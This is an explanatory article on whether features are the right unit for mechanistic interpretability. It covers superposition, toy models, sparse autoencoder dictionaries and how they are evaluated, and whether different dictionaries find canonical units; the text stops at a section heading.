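# Whether features are the right unit for understanding how neural networks reason

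## What is a feature, and why look for features at all?

A feature is a variable that a trained neural network is hypothesized to represent and use, such as whether a passage is in French or whether a sentence is a question. People design a network's training procedure, but the training itself sets the network's billions of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability studies those numbers and the activity they produce to explain how the network gets from input to output. This requires units that are small enough to understand one at a time and that together account for what the network does. Since about 2022, the leading candidate has been the feature, usually pictured as a direction in the network's internal activity. It is an open question whether trained networks compute with features or whether researchers impose them as a convenient description. The debate intensified in October and November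 2026, when several groups argued that an older unit, the single neuron, can be interpreted after all.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The list has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and many thousands in large current models. The stream passes through a stack of blocks, each of which reads from it and adds a result back in. Within each block, an attention layer moves information between token positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately through a hidden layer of neurons.

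An MLP neuron multiplies each entry of the residual stream by a separate weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinearity to get its activation. The simplest nonlinearity is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then scales a fixed list of output weights by its activation and adds the result to the stream. It works as a detector, because the weighted sum measures how well the stream matches a template, and the output weights determine what the neuron writes when there is a match.

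A list of n numbers is an arrow in a space of n dimensions, and the space of all the activations a layer could have is its activation space. Much of what follows uses the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For arrows of length one, the dot product is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A neuron's weighted sum is a dot product, so every neuron picks out one direction in the stream it reads from.

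### Why researchers looked past the neuron

Neurons were the obvious units to start with. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special among all the directions in an MLP layer's activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate it arbitrarily, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model. There is therefore no special reason to expect its individual entries to be meaningful, while individual neurons might be. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 examined the neurons of recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

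Many other neurons looked polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several apparently unrelated things. The research note *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reviews the evidence. In one small language model, the neurons that researchers examined fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. In a much larger study, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for some 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, but the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of them, fewer than 2%. The best-known example, a neuron in a vision model that responded to both cats and cars, is now disputed. The GPT-4 figure also needs careful interpretation, because it measures how often one model could describe a neuron briefly. A neuron can fail that test because it responds to unrelated things or because the one thing it tracks is hard to describe.

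None of this was surprising to an older school of thought. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton described networks that spread each concept over many units, and the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that the meaningful coordinates of such a network may be patterns across units, with no unit meaning anything alone. The phrase "distributed representation" has been ambiguous ever since. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with sixteen items, made from four shapes in four colours. A network could give each item its own neuron, use one neuron for each shape and one for each colour, or number the items in binary with only four neurons. People have called both the second and third schemes "distributed", although the second splits the input into independent properties that make sense alone, while the third fits more items into fewer neurons.

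### Concepts as directions

The modern idea of a feature grew out of word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. A famous result held that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction of their own. From this and similar findings came the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues break into two claims. One is decomposability: a network's activations consist of features that are understandable independently of each other. The other is linearity: each feature corresponds to a direction. If feature 1 has the value x₁ and the direction w₁, and so on for the rest, the activation vector is

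h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Under the linear representation hypothesis, concepts combine by addition, and the further the vector extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text. Detecting irony, for example, takes a lot of nonlinear computation, but under this hypothesis the network still records the result along a straight line.

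There are reasons to expect a network built largely from weighted sums to store features as directions. A neuron in the next layer can read a linearly stored feature in one step, with a dot product, while most other formats would take several layers to decode. What a later layer learns about one direction also carries over to combinations of features that never occurred in training. Experiments support the idea too. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations with labelled examples, can often read a concept from a single direction. Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations, often change its behaviour in the expected way. There are exceptions, such as quantities that seem to lie along curves.

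### More directions than dimensions

If features are stored as perpendicular directions, reading one with a dot product picks up nothing from the others. But a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, and a language model seems to need many more features than that. It stores information about minor public figures, obscure towns and programming libraries, each of which turns up perhaps once in a million tokens. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which reports work on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, classes superposition as one kind of distributed representation and traces the modern notion to early studies of embeddings.

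High-dimensional spaces have room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. If we fill two lists of n entries with +1 or −1 by coin toss and scale both to length one, their dot product is a sum of n terms, each +1/n or −1/n at random. The terms mostly cancel, leaving a total of typically about 1/√n in size. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees.

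Larger overlaps are exponentially rare. In n dimensions, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than some tolerance ε is at most 2·exp(−nε²/2). N such lists form about N²/2 pairs, so if N is below exp(nε²/4), the expected number of pairs that exceed the tolerance is less than one. At least one possible draw must then have no such pairs. With a tolerance of 0.1, this argument guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions. Doubling the number of dimensions to 8,192 squares that count, to about 780 million.

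Even when a layer has room for many directions, the values stored along them may not be readable, because small overlaps between directions add up when many features are active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, compares two ways of reading the values back. A single linear map that handles every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number active at once. An elaborate search for the smallest set of features that explains the activations can work with a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number. A network layer has only a linear map and a simple nonlinearity, so how much it can store depends heavily on sparsity, meaning how few features are active at a time.

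### Three features in a plane

The smallest interesting case is a layer with two dimensions that must store three features, each either on (1) or off (0). We represent each feature as an arrow of length one and set the arrows 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of every pair is cos 120° = −0.5. To store an input, we add up the arrows of the features that are on. To read it back, we take the dot product of the sum with each arrow and apply a ReLU. The last column below assumes that each feature is on for 5% of inputs, independently of the others.

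| Features on | Readouts | After the ReLU | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 85.7% |
| One | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 13.5% |
| Two | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.7% |
| Three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.01% |

When one feature is on, all the crosstalk is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the readout is exact. When two are on, the readout gives both at half strength. When all three are on, the arrows cancel, and as Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder could distinguish the result from that of an empty input. But two or more features are on together in only about 0.7% of inputs.

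The alternative is to store two features on perpendicular axes, drop the third and always guess its average. When each feature is on 5% of the time, this gives a mean squared error of 0.0475 per input, about twelve times the triangle's 0.0039. The triangle's advantage shrinks as the features become more common and disappears once each is on a third of the time. It also depends on the ReLU's nonlinearity, because the best linear readout of the triangle does no better than dropping one feature.

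Superposition is a hypothesis about why researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and each feature lies along a direction, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features each align with their own neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so rotating them back fully separates the features again.

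*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes other reasons a neuron can appear to represent several features. A small network that multiplies two numbers x and y most naturally uses the squares of x + y and x − y, so its neurons seem to mix the two inputs even though the network has enough space to keep them separate. Features may also share a neuron simply because they usually occur together. The note's author still suspects that superposition causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models, and acknowledges having no clear demonstration of the alternatives there. The distinction matters in practice because a suitable rotation will expose features that are merely rotated relative to the neurons, but no rotation can expose features in superposition, so researchers must look for more directions than the space has dimensions.

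### What the toy models showed

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether training actually leads networks to store features this way, using networks small enough to understand completely. They generated artificial inputs with n entries, each standing for one feature. An entry was zero with a set probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the input x into m dimensions, fewer than n, by computing h = Wx, and then computed ReLU(Wᵀh + b) as its reconstruction of x. Training minimized the squared error, with more weight on features that the researchers had marked as important. Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, so the researchers could see each feature's learned direction by inspecting W.

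With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When the features were almost always active, it stored only the two most important, on perpendicular axes. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

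Storing a feature lowers the network's error, but overlap between features raises it. In the linear network, once all the dimensions are in use, the overlap from another feature always adds more error than storing it removes. With a ReLU, a negative overlap adds no error as long as only one feature is active, and a slightly negative bias removes the error from small positive overlaps too.

As Elhage and colleagues varied a feature's importance and sparsity, it switched abruptly between being left out, sharing dimensions with other features, and having a dimension to itself. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, they found that the features formed regular shapes. Each feature took up half a dimension in opposite pairs, two thirds in triangles like the one above, and three quarters in tetrahedra.

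Networks compute with features as well as store them, so "Toy Models of Superposition" also tested whether a network could compute the absolute value of each feature. The absolute value of a number is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per feature if no neurons are shared. A network with 40 neurons and 100 features learned a useful approximation for more features than it had neurons, provided the features were sparse enough. At the sparsest settings, every neuron was highly polysemantic. Based on these results, the paper conjectures that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

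Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the core results, though the Redwood group found that the boundaries between regimes shifted a good deal depending on the nonlinearity. In the original paper, Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks" and suspected that the elegant geometry was at least partly an artifact of the set-up. Their evidence that the results apply to real networks was indirect. Real layers contain both clean and polysemantic neurons, as the toy ones do, and polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of one vision model, where features are presumably rarer.

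The design also limits what the experiment can show. The experimenters built the artificial inputs from separate, sparse features, and found that a small network given such features will put them in superposition. This doesn't show whether the language a network learns from is also made up of such features.

### Superposition in trained language models

The most quantitative link to real models concerns scaling laws, the regular pattern by which a model's prediction error falls as the model grows. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) added an adjustable training term to the toy model that pushed the feature vectors towards either zero or length one. When the vectors were pushed towards zero, the network stored only the most common features, and its error followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did. When they were pushed towards length one,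 the network stored every feature, with overlaps, and its error fell roughly in inverse proportion to its width for a wide range of frequency patterns. This happens because the overlaps cause the error, and the squared overlap between many vectors packed into m dimensions is about 1/m.

They then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and took its direction from the model's final output matrix. The mean squared overlaps shrank roughly as 1/m, and the error fell with width as a power law with exponent 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted exponent of 1.

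This is evidence that crowding in activation space affects how well language models perform, but it concerns tokens, which are known in advance, whereas the features in dispute are unknown variables in the middle layers. A vocabulary of more than fifty thousand tokens has to share a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap at the output is unavoidable. Randomly chosen directions would also give overlaps of about 1/m. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer layers contribute errors that their analysis does not model, and that they did not study why language models end up in strong superposition.

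Work from 2026 also suggests that overlap between features is not always noise. The toy models mostly used features that occur independently, whereas words and topics come in clusters. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a network trained to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of internet text. When two features tend to appear together, an overlap between their directions can help. For example, if a readout for "beach" also responds slightly to "sand", that response will usually be correct, because the two words often appear together. Features in this network formed clusters by meaning and cyclical arrangements, much as they do in real language models. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues, from a fairly small set of features matched with human ratings, that language models use the angles between related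 features to encode relations. If so, a list of features alone leaves out some of what the network has stored. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models generally as a hypothesis, four years after the toy models.

### Some concepts, or all computation?

The name "linear representation hypothesis" is used for both a weak claim and a much stronger one. The weak claim is that some of the concepts a network uses are directions in its activation space. Evidence from probes and steering vectors widely supports this, and few researchers dispute it. The stronger claim, called the strong feature hypothesis, is that all of a network's computation can be described in terms of such directions. Confirmed examples can't establish this, however many there are, because a model could represent thousands of concepts as directions and still do much of its computation in some other format.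 Neither claim guarantees that people will understand the directions. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and add that it need not have a natural description in human terms.

The word "feature" has no settled definition either. Elhage and colleagues consider three without committing to one. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat plus car" counts as much as "cat", and the definition doesn't capture the idea that some variables are more basic than others. If a feature is a property that people can understand, then unfamiliar chemistry discovered by a protein-folding model would not count until chemists understood it. They lean towards the third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but concede that it is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply to an existing network because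 it refers to one that nobody has trained.

Much disagreement about features comes from evidence for one kind of claim being offered in support of another. Shi and colleagues separate six kinds, roughly from least to most demanding:

- the activations contain some information about the feature;
- a decoder of a stated type can read its value accurately;
- the data pin down the feature's direction itself;
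- the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations;
- intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway;
- an account in terms of features predicts the effects of changes that nobody used in building it.

A successful probe supports a claim near the top of this list, but the strong hypothesis requires evidence for the claim at the bottom, across all of a network's behaviour.

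Features attracted people concerned with AI safety because they raised the hope of a complete account of what a model computes. Testing a model's behaviour can show that it sometimes deceives but cannot show that it never will. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that a full inventory of a model's features would allow claims about everything the model computes, such as that no feature related to deception plays a part in a given circuit (a set of internal units and connections that together produce a behaviour). A partial inventory, which is all that the weak hypothesis guarantees, would not support such claims.

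They saw three ways to get such an inventory from networks in superposition. The first was to train models without superposition, which would probably perform much worse. The second was to search an ordinary model's activations for a set of directions larger than the number of dimensions, and the third was to combine the two approaches. The search doesn't change the model, but nobody knows beforehand how many directions there are to find. For a large language model, they estimated, the search would require factoring a table of something like millions of neurons by billions of tokens.

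## How does a sparse dictionary extract features?

Anthropic's interpretability team tried to train models without superposition but gave up because individual neurons stayed polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together. Each feature predicts a different next token. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 when A is present but only 1/3 otherwise, so its loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the model can always give the correct token a probability of 1/2, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours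 the polysemantic neuron, because it gives the lower loss.

Bricken and colleagues then searched an ordinary model's activations for a large set of directions, called a dictionary. When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of them add up to the same activation vector, so the search favors sparse combinations, which use few directions. Finding the sparsest exact combination is computationally impractical in general, so they used an approximation, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which could learn from billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model could not read. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so its ability to extract features should be similar to the model's own.

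### Training the dictionary

An SAE takes in an activation vector x with n entries and computes the activations f of M latents, where M is usually much larger than n. It then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each latent takes the dot product of x with its own row of W_enc, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity σ, which was a ReLU in the early versions. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has a direction, which is its column of W_dec, and the decoder scales every direction by the latent's activation and adds up the results. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, collect its activations and adjust the SAE's weights to minimize

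‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. The decoder directions usually have a fixed length of one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. The language model doesn't change during training, and nobody specifies which concepts the SAE should find. Many papers call the resulting units "features". *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls them latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model is supposed to contain.

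For the three features stored 120 degrees apart in a plane, a correct dictionary has three latents, one along each feature's direction. The latents give the same readouts as before, so the SAE reconstructs a single active feature exactly, but when two are active, it reconstructs their sum at half the correct length.

In this example, a dictionary with twice as many latents as there are features can score better on the training objective than the correct dictionary. With six latents, the SAE could use three for the single features and three for the pairs, since each pair of arrows adds up to an arrow of length one in its own direction. It would then reconstruct every input exactly with at most one latent active.

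The L1 penalty also distorts the activations. If a feature is on at strength 1 and its latent fires at f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent fires at 0.9, so it understates the feature by 10%. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe several designs that avoid this:

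- Gated SAEs decide whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it fires.
- TopK SAEs keep the K largest latent activations for each token and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged and values below it become zero.

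JumpReLU SAEs are usually trained with an L0 penalty, which counts the active latents instead of adding up their activations. In the example above, the loss for an active latent becomes (1 − f)² + λ, which is lowest at f = 1. McDougall and colleagues found JumpReLU slightly better overall than the alternatives.

None of these designs determines how many latents should be active, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a synthetic experiment with data generated from 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with K set to 20, but only 23.4% with K set to 50.

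### Finding out what a latent stands for

Training produces a numbered list of latents without names. Researchers usually begin by reading the passages on which a latent fires most strongly, but these can mislead. Bricken and colleagues point out that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until their weaker activations are examined, so they sampled text from the whole range of activations.

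Dictionaries are too large for people to read, so language models now write most of the descriptions of their latents. One model is given text on which a latent fires and proposes a description. A model given only the description then predicts how strongly the latent will fire on new text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. McDougall and colleagues used a simpler test, in which the model sorted a shuffled list of passages into those that activate the latent and those that don't. They found that rarely firing latents tend to score higher.

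A latent's description can more easily score well if the passages that don't activate the latent are unrelated to the description. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend including near misses and checking that the description doesn't fit other latents equally well. It is also easier to check that a concept is present when a latent fires than that the latent fires whenever the concept is present. The second check requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, which is hard to collect for anything abstract.

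To test what a latent does, researchers set it to zero (ablation) or force it to a high value (steering) and observe the model's output, since a description of what activates the latent does not establish its effect. If they replace the original activation x with the edited reconstruction, they also introduce the SAE's reconstruction error, which may change the output. They can avoid this by adding only the change from the edit to x, which gives x + W_dec(f′ − f), where f and f′ are the original and edited latents.

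Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a pathway the model did not ordinarily use. So even a clean, successful edit shows only that a direction can influence the output. We need further evidence to show that the model normally uses the direction that way.

### From one layer to a production model

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096. One of its latents responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. No single neuron responded as specifically to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity was most similar to the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English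 languages.

One author compared typical latents with typical neurons by rating samples without knowing which kind of unit they came from. The ratings covered 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons, and reflected how specific an explanation was and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens the unit made more likely. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater could not form a hypothesis. Anthropic's model Claude also used written descriptions of the units to identify which tokens they promoted. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

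These are large differences, but a one-layer model is an easy case. Its MLP neurons affect the output almost linearly, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this makes linear features more likely. In May 2024 the same team therefore applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a widely used commercial model. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

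One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in images and in text in several languages, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers set this latent to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to errors in code, including division by zero and a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising its value made the model invent an error message for correct code, while lowering it made the model predict what faulty code would have output without the fault.

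A third latent fired on functions that add numbers, including one that added only by calling another function. When the researchers activated this latent on a function that multiplies, the model output 3 for 1 times 2 and described the function as returning a sum.

The best argument for latents is that they predict things that were not used to find them. The SAE's training used only activation vectors, with no labels, images or information about how later layers use the activations. We would not expect an arbitrary division of those vectors to produce units that respond to pictures of the right object, or whose effects on the output match descriptions that people wrote by looking at the input.

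Some latents also seem to correspond to intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. The team gave Claude a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, and asked it to complete "John feels". The latents for wanting to be alone and for sadness had the largest effect on the answer "sad". A latent for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" was among those that fired most strongly, but it had much less effect on the answer.

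The team chose these examples partly because they were easy to interpret, but it also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Descriptions of the latents predicted their activity significantly better than descriptions of the neurons did. The latents were also not simply copies of neurons. For 82% of those sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers correlated with the latent above 0.3.

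Coverage was much weaker. Claude could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A dictionary with N working latents generally had one for a concept only if the concept appeared at least about once every N tokens. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. The model may still represent such a concept by combining broader latents, much as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City.

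### Public dictionaries in 2026

Researchers can now download dictionaries for every layer of several open models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its largest dictionaries have about a million latents, and most are designed to have between 10 and 150 active per token. It also includes transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides dictionaries for every layer of the 1.7-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions and for some layers of an 8-billion-parameter version.

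Reconstruction quality varies with depth and with the measure used. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, He and colleagues found that replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction hurt the model's performance little in the first two layers, much more in the next few, and then gradually less in deeper layers. Allowing more latents to be active barely changed how much of the activations' variance the dictionaries explained, but generally preserved more of the model's performance.

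McDougall and colleagues write that there is no consensus on how to measure a dictionary's quality reliably. They trained some dictionaries a second time with an added penalty for changing the language model's predictions, to favour latents that affect those predictions over latents that only help with reconstruction. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team had by then deprioritized basic research on tools like SAEs.

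### What a dictionary leaves out

The Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The figure reported for newer dictionaries is often over 99%, but this can be misleading. Language models produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, which can put nearly all of the variance in a middle layer along one direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so it gets a high score even if it reconstructs the rest poorly.

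*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) quantifies the effect. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the variance outside that direction is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained fraction. In GPT-2, w is 97%, so a dictionary that explains 99.6% of the total variance leaves about 14% of the rest unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a dictionary that explained 99.96% of the total missed 33% of the rest.

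Delisle and Tan's standard dictionaries missed between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, depending on the model. These dictionaries were small, with four latents per dimension, and larger ones may do better. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of variance is about twice as high outside that direction as it is overall, a much milder distortion. Removing the dominant direction before training and restoring it afterwards cut the remaining error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models Delisle and Tan tested.

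To find out how much the missing part matters to the model, which variance doesn't show, researchers replace the real activations with the reconstruction and measure the increase in the language model's loss. Papers often report the result as "loss recovered", which compares this increase with the increase from setting the activations to zero. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with their main dictionary and 94.5% with the largest. The percentage depends heavily on how much zeroing the activations raises the loss. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2, zeroing the activations raises it to 12, and the reconstruction raises it to 3. The dictionary has recovered 90% of the loss, but the remaining increase of 1 means that the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

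In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq proposed restating the increase in loss as lost training compute, meaning how much less compute it would take to train a model that performs as badly as the one with the SAE inserted. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in loss can correspond to a large reduction in compute. For example, if loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss only 12% higher.

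*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a TopK dictionary of 16 million latents built for GPT-4. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the activations at one layer, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about 10% of its compute. Bushnaq knew of no better result and guessed that most other dictionaries would reduce performance to the level of a model trained with 1% to 10% of the compute, or less. Bushnaq also pointed out that studying a circuit requires inserting dictionaries at several layers at once.

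Gao largely agreed, and said that loss recovered against a zero baseline gives misleadingly large numbers. But Gao also wanted to judge dictionaries by how well people can explain when each latent fires. Neel Nanda, a co-author of *Gemma Scope 2*, also accepted the point, but cautioned that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into compute. Nanda guessed that SAEs could be useful despite a large loss of effective compute.

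The loss increase shows that the dictionary misses something the model uses, but not how much, so the 10% figure does not mean that the dictionary found 10% of GPT-4's features. Small errors in many common features could raise the loss as much as missing a large number of rare ones. Bushnaq noted that a dictionary could miss half, or even nine tenths, of a model's features and raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

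The makeup of the missing part matters for the strong feature hypothesis. If it is just rarer features, larger dictionaries should eventually capture them. Work by Engels and colleagues on this "dark matter", which Delisle and Tan cite, suggests a more complicated answer. They found that a simple linear function of the original activations could predict much of the error, and that larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. The rest of the error seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, and new SAEs trained on it performed worse, but it still accounted for a proportional share of the increase in loss.

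This is evidence against the hope that a big enough dictionary would give a complete inventory, but it doesn't prove that the model stores something other than directions. The encoder may also cause some of the error, because it computes all the latents in a single step. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe work showing that a separate search for each input can find better combinations from the same dictionary. In the triangle example, the SAE reconstructs every pair of features at half strength even though its three latents point in exactly the right directions.

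## Do different dictionaries find the same features?

If a model computes with a fixed set of features, separate searches of the same model should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller parts).

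Researchers test this by training several dictionaries on the same model and changing one thing at a time, such as the number of latents, the training data or the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. The numbering of latents is arbitrary, so researchers must first match the latents of one dictionary with those of another. They usually compare latents by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two decoder directions scaled to length one. Most studies count a similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. That is far above chance, since among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.15. But a similarity of 0.7 means an angle of about 46 degrees, so two matched latents can still differ considerably.

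### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting. The larger dictionary may only be describing the same thing in finer detail, but even then, whether base64 gets a single latent depends on how many latents the researcher chooses.

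Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short". But if the direction of the "short" latent also includes the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can represent both features with that latent alone. The general latent then doesn't fire on "short", or on any other word whose latent has absorbed the feature in the same way. Someone reading the passages where the general latent fires would see nothing wrong, because the only errors are in passages where it should fire but doesn't. Ablating it would also fail to remove the concept from the words it misses.

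### Taking dictionaries apart

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by "stitching" dictionaries together. They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error falls if an added latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and rises if the smaller dictionary already covers that information, because the reconstruction then counts it twice. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

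In GPT-2, adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one tended to reduce the reconstruction error if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and tended to increase the error if it had a closer match. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of these responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of about 0.3. The team moved from 768 latents to 12,288 in steps, adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of overlapping ones, and the reconstruction improved on average at each step.

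This shows that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, but a small dictionary would be incomplete even if features were atomic. The bigger problem for atomic features is that some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller ones, as if they combined them. For example, a larger dictionary might replace the latents for "blue" and "square" with a single latent for "blue square", so that representing a blue square takes one active latent instead of two.

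Leask and colleagues tested whether latents break down into parts by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries consist partly of combinations of latents found in smaller ones.

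The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. This is a lot for so few parts, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random direction in 768 dimensions. But the unexplained 45% might include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The decomposition also shows that the directions share components, but not that the model builds "Einstein" from them. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

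### Changing the seed and the data

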